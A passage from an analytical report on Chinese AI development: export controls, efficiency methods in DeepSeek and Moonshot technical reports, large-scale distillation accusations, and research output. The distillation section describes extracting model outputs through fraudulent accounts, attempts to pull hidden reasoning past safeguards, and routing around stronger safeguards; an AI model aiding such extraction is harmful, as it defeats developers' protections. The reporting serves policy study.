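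Events in 2026 partly test the critics' view that American bans were the main force behind China's push for its own chips. If they were, the push should have eased when Washington approved the H200. Instead, Beijing kept most of the chips out while companies were paying triple prices for them. McGuire had dismissed China's earlier refusal of the H20 as "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. That explanation looks weaker now that Beijing has also turned away most of the better chips, though Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell. Beijing may have concluded from the bans of 2022 to 2025 that American supply is unreliable, in which case the controls did speed up self-reliance and lifting them cannot undo that. But selling China more chips no longer looks like a reliable way to keep it dependent on Nvidia.

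Huawei's growth up to 2025 is weak evidence of self-reliance because so much of it may have depended on dies made by TSMC. In McGuire's central forecast, Huawei makes 900,000 910C-type chips across 2025 and 2026. These would need 1.8 million dies, fewer than the nearly 3 million TSMC had supplied. The Ascend 950 is a better test of self-reliance because it is a new design that can't use the old dies.

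Participants in the dispute also treat two kinds of control as one. A ban on selling finished chips reduces the compute available to Chinese developers and shifts their demand to Huawei. Controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limit how much of that demand Huawei can meet. The evidence that controls slow China is much stronger for the second kind, because SMIC's old machines and the unfinished chips of 2025 show where production is held up. These controls have gaps, and US senators have proposed bills that would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

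Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a conflict in American policy between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and considers a middle path most likely. Chinese developers would then have to plan for years without knowing which chips they will be able to buy. They would have good reason to make their software run on both Nvidia's and Huawei's hardware, even if using only one would be more efficient.

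## Efficiency in the developers' technical reports

Chinese developers have limited control over how many chips they can get, but they can get more work out of each one. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI explain how in the technical reports that accompany their open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights to check the number of parameters and how much memory the model needs, but outsiders cannot check how many tokens it trained on, how long the run took or how many experiments failed.

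Training efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Serving efficiency is how little arithmetic and memory the finished model needs per token. Efficiency per solved task also depends on how many tokens the model writes before it gets the answer right, so a model that needs little computation per token can still need a lot per task.

### The $5.6 million training run

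The most famous efficiency claim concerns DeepSeek V3. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek states that V3 has 37 billion active parameters, that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and that pretraining took 2.664 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the run needed

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 2.664 million hours equal about 9.6 billion seconds, so each chip performed roughly 340 trillion useful operations a second. An H800 can in theory perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many 8-bit ones. DeepSeek got about 35% of the chip's 16-bit speed, or 17% of its 8-bit speed. Neither figure is unusually high, so the reported hours are believable.

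*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) arrives at a similar result without using DeepSeek's token count. It assumes 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for how much text to train a model on. For a model of V3's dimensions, its formulas give 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. The agreement makes it unlikely that DeepSeek hid a much larger final run, but it does not prove that the token count is right.

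DeepSeek converted the hours into dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

The company says this total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data, which would include any failed runs. It also excludes salaries. The rental price covers the hardware only for the two months of the run, while a company that owns its chips has to pay for them up front. The post-training figure of 5,000 hours also looks too low. V3 learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the figure is unlikely to include the training of that model.

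The $5.6 million figure for training V3 could leave out far more research spending than it covers. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost about $36 million to rent for a year at $2 per chip per hour. The V3 run accounts for less than a sixth of that. If DeepSeek used the chips for experiments during the rest of the year, those experiments cost more than five times as much as the run. Comparing $5.6 million with the total an American company spends on developing a model is therefore misleading.

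### Using a small part of a large network

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 5.5% of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It has many small experts instead of a few large ones, plus shared experts that process every token. The shared experts can learn what is useful for nearly all tokens, so the others can specialise. DeepSeek had already used this design in V2, earlier in 2024.

The main difficulty is spreading tokens evenly across the experts. An expert that receives many tokens gets more training, so it scores better and receives even more, while rarely used experts stop improving. The chips that hold the most heavily used experts also become a bottleneck. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, the algorithm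 lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bonus affects only which experts a token goes to, not how much weight their output gets.

Kimi K3 has 896 such experts per layer and sends each token to 16 of them. With so many experts, V3's method tends to adjust the bonuses too slowly or too far. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that Moonshot instead calculates the right bonuses directly from the scores in one batch of tokens.

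The parameter and token counts in the reports make it possible to estimate the pretraining compute of several models with the same rule. The figures for V4 come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and those for K2 from *Kimi K2* (2025):

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
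| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

Training V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute than training V3, yet DeepSeek reports that after pretraining it beat V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most internal tests. If the tests are fair, that is a real gain in training efficiency. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on more than twice as much text as V3, but with about a third of the active parameters. Having fewer active parameters also made the finished model much cheaper to run.

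DeepSeek and Moonshot have used much of the compute they saved to build larger models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about three times as much compute as V3. Moonshot's K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to its technical report, so each token takes almost three times as much arithmetic as in V3.

### 8-bit arithmetic and slow links

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, a chip can in theory multiply twice as fast, and the data take up half the memory. But 8 bits cover only a small range of values. If one value in a table is very large, the software has to scale the whole table down to fit it, and the small values lose precision or turn into zeros.

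DeepSeek dealt with this by scaling small groups of numbers separately, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. The H800 is also imprecise when it adds up the results of 8-bit multiplications, which caused errors of up to almost 2% in long sums in a preliminary test. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. Sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the component that chooses experts, stay at higher precision. DeepSeek tested the method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. Their training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

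The other obstacle was communication between chips. V3's experts are spread across chips in many servers, and moving tokens between them took about as long as the computation. If the chips had done one after the other, they would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek developed a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a chip compute on one batch of tokens while it exchanges data for another. The company also sends each token to at most four servers, because the links between servers carry 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 within a server.

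The four-server limit saves traffic between servers, where American clusters of the same generation had similar speeds. To comply with export controls, Nvidia slowed the H800's links within a server. This work therefore does not seem to be a direct answer to the controls, and an American developer with the same model would have faced much of the same problem.

For V4, DeepSeek went further and combined communication and computation in a single program. The program processes the experts in waves, so chips compute one wave while the data for the next arrive. DeepSeek reports that ordinary inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with a good program that doesn't combine the two, and that work with small batches, such as reinforcement learning, ran up to 1.96 times as fast. The company tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips.

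DeepSeek also calculated how fast the links need to be. In V4-Pro, one gigabyte per second of link speed supplies enough data for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. A Huawei Ascend 950, which performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, would need roughly 160 gigabytes per second, the same speed as the links inside DeepSeek's H800 servers. DeepSeek advises chipmakers to aim for this balance because faster links would bring little benefit.

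### Compressing the memory of earlier text

A model generates each token using the earlier ones, through a process called attention. Every earlier token has a key, which determines how relevant it is, and a value, which holds its content. The chips store the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. The cache grows with the text, and the chips have to read it for every new token, so in long conversations storing and reading it can take more memory and time than anything else.

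V3 has 128 attention "heads" in each layer, and each head uses keys and values of 128 numbers. Standard attention would have to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2, compresses them into 512 numbers that all heads share and adds 64 that encode the token's position, for a total of 576, a reduction by a factor of 57. V3 has 61 layers, so at two bytes per number, the stored keys and values for a text of 128,000 tokens take up 9 gigabytes instead of 512.

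DeepSeek's advantage over its competitors was smaller than the factor of 57 suggests, because many developers had already moved away from standard attention. In a common alternative, groups of heads share their keys and values. With eight shared sets, a layer stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token, 3.6 times as many as a layer of V3.

Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, calculate that working directly on the compressed data can also take up to 3.4 times as much arithmetic per token. This trade-off is good on a chip with fast arithmetic, such as the H800, but worse on the H20 or Huawei's chips, which are stronger in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic.

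V3.2 reduced the arithmetic with sparse attention. For each token, a small indexer that needs little compute scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention processes only those with the highest scores. The main attention's work per token no longer grows with the length of the text, but the indexer still has to scan every earlier token and the cache still holds them all.

V4 shrinks the cache by alternating two kinds of attention layer. One merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, then uses an indexer to select the most relevant merged entries. The other merges much larger groups and reads all the merged entries. Both keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

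DeepSeek estimates that with a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. These savings are for extremely long texts. In a short conversation, V4-Pro probably needs about a third more arithmetic per token than V3.2, because attention takes up little of the arithmetic and V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, compared with V3.2's 37 billion.

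DeepSeek continued in this direction with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The report is subtitled "Pushing the Limits of KV Cache Compression" and presents the model as a way to run agents on long tasks at lower cost. An agent that works for hours keeps adding to its record of commands and results, which enlarges the cache, so a company that sells agents benefits from compressing it whether or not the company is short of chips.

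### Kimi's optimiser and attention design

Moonshot first concentrated on getting its model to learn more from each token. For K2, it adapted Muon, an optimiser, which is the algorithm that uses a model's errors to adjust its parameters. Muon evens out the changes to each table of parameters so that a few strong patterns don't dominate the rest. In large models, Muon could let attention scores grow until training became unstable, so Moonshot added a step that limits the scores and called the result MuonClip. K2 trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in its error.

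Methods spread quickly between the companies. DeepSeek used Muon for most of V4's parameters, with a different safeguard against growing attention scores. Moonshot uses DeepSeek's latent attention in 24 of K3's 93 layers, according to the model card.

The other 69 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which has no growing cache. Each head keeps one table of 128 by 128 numbers that sums up all the earlier text. For every new token, the head does the following:

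1. It fades the old contents of the table at rates that depend on the token.
2. It removes what the table currently returns for the token's key.
3. It writes the token's value in its place.

Processing the millionth token takes the same amount of computation as processing the tenth. But a fixed-size table can't store every detail of a long text, so Moonshot kept full attention in some layers.

codepointer's figures show what the mixture saves. A latent-attention layer stores 1,152 bytes per token, so 93 of them would need about 112 gigabytes for a text of just over a million tokens. K3 needs about 29 gigabytes, nearly four times less. For texts under about 2,900 tokens, K3 uses more memory than the alternative, because the tables take up some 230 megabytes however short the request is.

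Serving customers reduces the saving. Many requests begin with the same text, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and providers want to reuse the work already done on that text. An ordinary cache makes this easy because it has a separate entry for each token. K3's tables blend all the tokens, so the server has to save copies of the tables as it processes the text. Chen and colleagues cite one serving program that saves a copy every 32,000 tokens. They also expect Moonshot to replace latent attention in later models, because it is inefficient when an agent repeatedly adds long results to an already long text.

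K3 also changes how information moves from layer to layer. Normally, each layer adds its output to a running sum. Moonshot's Attention Residuals instead let a layer draw selectively on earlier outputs. Without them, a model needed 1.25 times as much compute to reach about the same quality. Moonshot puts K3's total "scaling efficiency", which *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes as model improvement for a given amount of compute, at about 2.5 times K2's. If the gains multiply, everything besides Attention Residuals, including better data, contributed a factor of about two.

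Moonshot stores K3's weights as 4-bit numbers to save memory. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, a quarter of what they would need at 16 bits. Moonshot also used K3 to speed up the model's own development. The company wrote in its launch announcement that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation.

### Which choices the developers attribute to hardware

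The reports often give a reason for a design choice, and it is not always a shortage of chips:

| Choice | Reason the developer gives | Hardware limit? |
|---|---|---|
| V3: at most four servers per token | Links between servers are slower than links within them | Yes |
| V3: more precise addition | The H800 adds 8-bit products imprecisely | Yes |
| V3: computing and communicating at once | Moving tokens takes as long as computing | Yes |
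| V4: computing in waves | The system can tolerate slower links | Yes |
| V4: compressed attention | The cost of attention rises steeply in long texts | No |
| K2: MuonClip | High-quality human text is becoming scarce | No |
| K3: 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | The formats work on many kinds of hardware | Partly |

The hardware reasons mostly concern low-level engineering, where every developer adapts its software to its chips. For larger decisions about model design, DeepSeek and Moonshot give reasons that would also apply to a company with plenty of chips. *Kimi K2* describes text as the scarce resource. Learning more from each token also saves compute, so Moonshot may have wanted to save both.

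This is only moderate evidence against the scarcity explanation. Companies write technical reports to explain their methods to other engineers, so a report might not mention export controls even if they mattered. A company that used restricted chips would also have a good reason to say little about its hardware. Small details can reveal more than the stated reasons. In the notes to K3's benchmark results, Moonshot says it ran one test on H20 chips, although the official version calls for H100s, and adjusted another to suit the H20. The company evidently had the weaker chip at hand and worked around its limits.

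### Cost per solved task

Customers care more about the cost of a finished task than the cost of a token. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was not significantly weaker or more expensive per token. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

Part of this range comes from how the companies charge. V4-Pro cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, about a fifth as much for cached input, and about three-quarters as much for output. If both models used the same number of tokens, an agent that reread a million cached tokens, took in 50,000 new ones and wrote 20,000 would cost 17 cents with V4-Pro and 20 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Reading a new 50,000-token document once and writing 5,000 tokens would cost 10 cents with V4-Pro and 6 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.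 DeepSeek's small cache probably helps it charge so little for cached input.

CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so its comparison leaves out money spent on failed attempts. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per solved task. The omission matters little here because the two models had similar success rates, but it would matter in a comparison between V4-Pro and a much stronger model. CAISI also excluded PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons. Its cost figures are prices, which include any profit or loss the developer accepts, so they are only indirect evidence of the compute a task requires.

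The computation needed for an answer also depends on how many tokens the model writes, and some Chinese models write a lot of them. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes V4-Pro's strong reasoning results to longer reasoning, and reports that the smaller V4-Flash can match V4-Pro on reasoning tasks if it gets a larger thinking budget. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and V4-Pro has 49 billion, so V4-Flash can write almost four times as many tokens before it uses more arithmetic than V4-Pro, leaving attention aside.

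K3 shows that an efficiently designed model can still be expensive per token and per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $10.57 per task on its private test of office work, about ten times as much as K2.6, partly because K3's token prices were higher and partly because it wrote more. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price its model as a discount substitute. On the wider Artificial Analysis index, however, K3 used fewer output tokens than K2.6. Heavy token use therefore depends on the model and the task and is not a general trait of Chinese models.

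### Whether Chinese developers are unusually efficient

Training methods improve everywhere, so a Chinese developer that needs less compute each year may only be keeping up. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range five to 14 months). At that rate, methods become about 2.8 times as efficient each year.

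Moonshot's claim for K3 fits this trend closely. K2 came out in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, so a 2.5-fold gain between them implies a halving time of about nine months. The comparison is rough because Epoch's data end in 2023 and Moonshot measured its own gain. Even if Moonshot's figure is accurate, the gain would be normal for the field.

A developer could improve at a normal rate and still be more efficient than its competitors. Comparing the compute used to train models of similar ability would test this. Meta published the necessary figures for Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model from July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 came out five months later, used less than a ninth of that compute and performed better in DeepSeek's tests. At Epoch's rate, five months of progress would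 reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.5.

DeepSeek was clearly more efficient than Meta, but much of the difference comes from Meta's decision not to use a mixture of experts, a design that Google researchers had published years earlier. Meta was also not the most advanced American developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts, token counts or chip hours of their leading models, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for them. These companies may have used similar methods before DeepSeek did.

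Secrecy also affects who gets credit. When a Chinese company publishes a method that an American company already uses in private, the Chinese company looks like the inventor. Outsiders also can't tell if a Chinese method is better than anything in American laboratories. The public evidence supports the view that DeepSeek and Moonshot are very good at saving compute, but it doesn't show that they are better at it than the leading American companies.

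Even a real Chinese lead in efficiency would be hard to keep, because American developers can read the Chinese reports, adopt whatever works and run it on many more chips. Chinese developers cannot read the equivalent American documents.

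## Evidence of training on American models' outputs

American companies keep their training methods private, but they sell access to their models, and a competitor can train on the models' outputs. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused most of the leading Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. The evidence that these developers did so is much stronger than the evidence of how much it helped them.

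### What one model can learn from another's outputs

In distillation, a weaker "student" model learns from examples produced by a stronger "teacher" model. Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, as Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its fast Gemini Flash models. Academics also distil commercial models, and most people in the field accept this as long as the resulting model doesn't compete with the teacher. Using the outputs to build a competing product breaches the American companies' terms of service.

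The original method requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training reduces

error with full access = −Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A customer usually sees only t, the token that the teacher wrote, so training can only reduce

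error with text alone = −ln q(t)

If the teacher assigns probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% to three possible next words, a student with full access gets all three numbers from one example. A student with only the text gets a single word and would need many samples to learn the proportions.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, prefers the term "synthetic data" for today's practice of training on other models' outputs. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he writes that most of it is fairly benign, for example using a strong model to process and refine existing data. The strong model can also grade the attempts of the model being trained or write practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

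The text a teacher model produces does not contain its weights or design. Toner stresses that distillation therefore cannot copy a whole model. It can only shorten or replace some stages of training. American companies hide most of their models' written reasoning and show customers a summary at most, and much of the dispute is about this hidden text.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later came Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The volumes in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published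 in September, were far larger:

| Developer | February disclosure | September disclosure | Daily average (September) | Main targets or uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May–July | 1.6 million | Agent tasks, software engineering |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May–July | 250,000 | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
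| Z.ai | not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Reasoning, grading, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Coding sessions, grading |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | | Agents, coding |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure | | Transcripts for training |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that in June, Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. This is well under half the rate in the September figures. Either Alibaba's use grew quickly, or Anthropic later found more of it.

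Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns to specific companies with high confidence, largely from technical data about the requests. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In MiniMax's case, the timing fitted the company's public product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic has published counts and descriptions but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

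The September disclosure also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If so, an evaluator who tests a Chinese model through the developer's service may partly be testing Claude. CAISI's results for V4-Pro don't have this problem, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers.

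On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, a Shanghai developer. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

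*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agencies also said distillation had let DeepSeek understate its $5.6 million training cost. V3's reported chip hours are plausible, so distillation is more likely another cost the figure leaves out than a sign that DeepSeek hid part of the final run.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance. The commerce ministry called them "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), which includes no reply from the companies themselves. The legal case could be weak even if the exchanges took place. Distillation against a provider's terms is a breach of contract, but Toner says only that it could potentially count as acquiring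 trade secrets by improper means.

Anthropic has an interest in the dispute because it competes with these companies and supports export controls. It argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, and Toner, who has no such commercial stake, calls the evidence strong. The agencies' advisory adds less evidence if it relies on the American companies' own data. Even so, all these reports are hard to explain unless large-scale distillation took place.

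### How much distillation could explain

A model trained on the outputs of the newest American models, a method called distillation, will trail them by the months it takes to collect the outputs, train and release. This would keep the lag fairly steady even when American developers speed up. Distillation could also help explain why Kimi K3 was only four to six months behind at its release, when a tenfold deficit in computing power could mean a lag of about 11 months.

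The other main argument for a large effect is that K3 was strong in coding and agent work but weak in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with hacking, so those outputs would contain few examples of such help. The skills Moonshot allegedly targeted in Claude also resemble those tested in K3's launch benchmarks, mostly agent work and vision.

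This explanation has several weaknesses. K3 was also far behind in research mathematics, which there is no reason for Claude's safeguards to block. Anthropic's own research found that distillation can improve a student model's cyber skills even when the exchanges contain little about cybersecurity. If that effect is strong, a lack of hacking examples should not have held K3 back so much. Moonshot also had commercial reasons to concentrate on coding and agents, whether or not it trained K3 on another model's outputs.

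Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, which left little time to collect its outputs and train on them. In its September account, Anthropic links Moonshot mainly to the older Opus models. It describes only one attempt to distill Fable, by Z.ai, which gave up and switched to models with weaker safeguards.

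The steady lag has other possible causes too. Published methods spread quickly, and researchers take unpublished ideas with them when they change jobs. Stolen training data could have a similar effect to distillation. Toner mentions that in April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies.

Lambert thinks distillation helps but is not a crucial factor. For the February figures, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly from MiniMax's exchanges. The dataset for the first stage of Olmo 3's post-training had about 20 billion tokens, so the estimated amount is enough to improve a model noticeably. But outputs from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, and developers need to do their own research to use them well.

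The September figures weaken one part of this argument. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but by Anthropic's count DeepSeek made 80 times as many in two weeks of July. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. The useful training text is probably much smaller, because each request an agent sends repeats most of the previous one, and Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary research assistant.

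Lambert's point about reinforcement learning is more convincing. The student model has to generate its own attempts at each task, which uses most of the compute. A teacher model cannot remove the need for that compute, but it can reduce the other work involved. Z.ai allegedly used Claude to write and grade tasks, and Alibaba allegedly used it to help build training environments.

DeepSeek's and Moonshot's published engineering is further evidence that training on American models' outputs has had a limited effect. A model would not learn to compress its key-value cache from Claude's answers, and those answers could replace only a small part of the text on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. In Osmonbekov's article, the chip analyst Brendan Burke credits Chinese developers' progress partly to forms of attention that need less compute. However, a company can save compute through better design and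 still depend on another model's outputs for agent skills.

Toner concludes that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind American ones. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions.

### Experiments on the value of hidden reasoning

Anthropic has published an experiment in which it trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that the first scored 80.4% on SWE-Bench Verified and the second 71.8%. This 8.6-point gap is larger than the seven-point gap between DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 in CAISI's tests, and CAISI judged V4-Pro to be about eight months behind overall.

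OpenAI found the same pattern in coding and defensive security, where student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, even after some further reinforcement learning (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

Both experiments compare two kinds of distillation, so they measure the value of the hidden reasoning, not the gain over having no teacher. A Chinese developer that lost access to Claude could also generate training data with its own models or with other open-weight ones. To measure the full effect on K3, Moonshot would have to train the same base model twice, with and without American outputs, and give both versions the same reinforcement learning. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that the results also depend on how many outputs the developer has and how much compute it can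 use to train the student.

Distillation could plausibly give Chinese developers several months of progress in coding and agent work, where the alleged campaigns were concentrated. The gain is probably smaller in other fields, but the experiments are too narrow to support an estimate for general capability.

### American restrictions and the next Chinese releases

In autumn 2026 the American companies made their models' reasoning much harder to obtain. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it gave up meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens of traffic. OpenAI disrupted a campaign that had begun in early July. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected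 reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic can measure only the distillation it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. Even if Alibaba's exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain over three months, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. Distillers can also turn to less protected models, and they keep the data they have already collected. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences look effective right after distillation but fail once the student model gets further training.

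The restrictions also disadvantage ordinary customers. O'Shei objects that developers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong.

In an April memo, Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese models released from October to December 2026 are a poor test of this, because their developers could have collected the data before the new safeguards took effect. Models that begin the later stages of their training in 2027 will be a better test. If distillation was a major factor, those models should fall further behind in coding and agent work first, while skills that the campaigns did not target should change less.

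Comparing skills is safer than comparing overall lags, because the American leaders have sped up and the November chip rule may slow Chinese developers at the same time. ByteDance and Tencent would be useful comparisons, since neither Anthropic nor the US agencies named them. If they kept pace while Alibaba and Moonshot fell back, losing access to American models' outputs would be a likely reason.

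Z.ai's models could provide an earlier test. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to acquire American models' cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 improved much more in hacking than in other fields, that would suggest targeted distillation works, though Z.ai could have achieved the gain with its own training tasks.

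## Research papers and researchers

Chinese developers can also learn from American ones legally, by reading their papers and hiring people who trained in the United States. China has a large research community of its own, which publishes more about AI than any other country's. Researchers' careers are better evidence of what a company can do than the number of papers it publishes, though papers are easy to count.

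### How China ranks in papers, patents and models

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) compiles some of the broadest counts for its annual AI Index. These come from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026):

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations of AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
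| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Citations of AI patents, 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

The publication count covers about 258,000 English-language works in computer science, including journal articles, conference papers, preprints and books. It leaves out papers in Chinese, so it understates China's output. A paper with authors in two countries counts once for each. The database lists no country for 39% of publications. If these come from the same mix of countries as the rest, China's actual share is about 29% and the American share about 12%.

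The United States does better on the more selective measures. Based on the shares in the table, the average American publication receives about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. Chinese applicants received six times as many AI patents as American applicants in 2024, but American patents have received far more citations since 2010. Part of that citation lead comes from earlier years, when the United States received a larger share of new AI patents. In 2015 its share was still 43%, far above China's.

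China is also catching up on selective measures. Between 2021 and 2024, the number of Chinese papers in the annual top 100 rose from 33 to 41, while the number of American papers fell from 64 to 46.

Leading AI conferences reject most of the papers they receive, so accepted papers are another selective measure. According to KrASIA, NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious conferences, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025. Tsinghua University was the most common author affiliation, ahead of Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed all the accepted papers and found that China had become the largest contributor. PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions* reports that mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for over half of the papers accepted by ICLR, another leading conference.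 This is weak evidence, because it is an automated summary of a press report and doesn't explain how it counts papers with authors from several countries.

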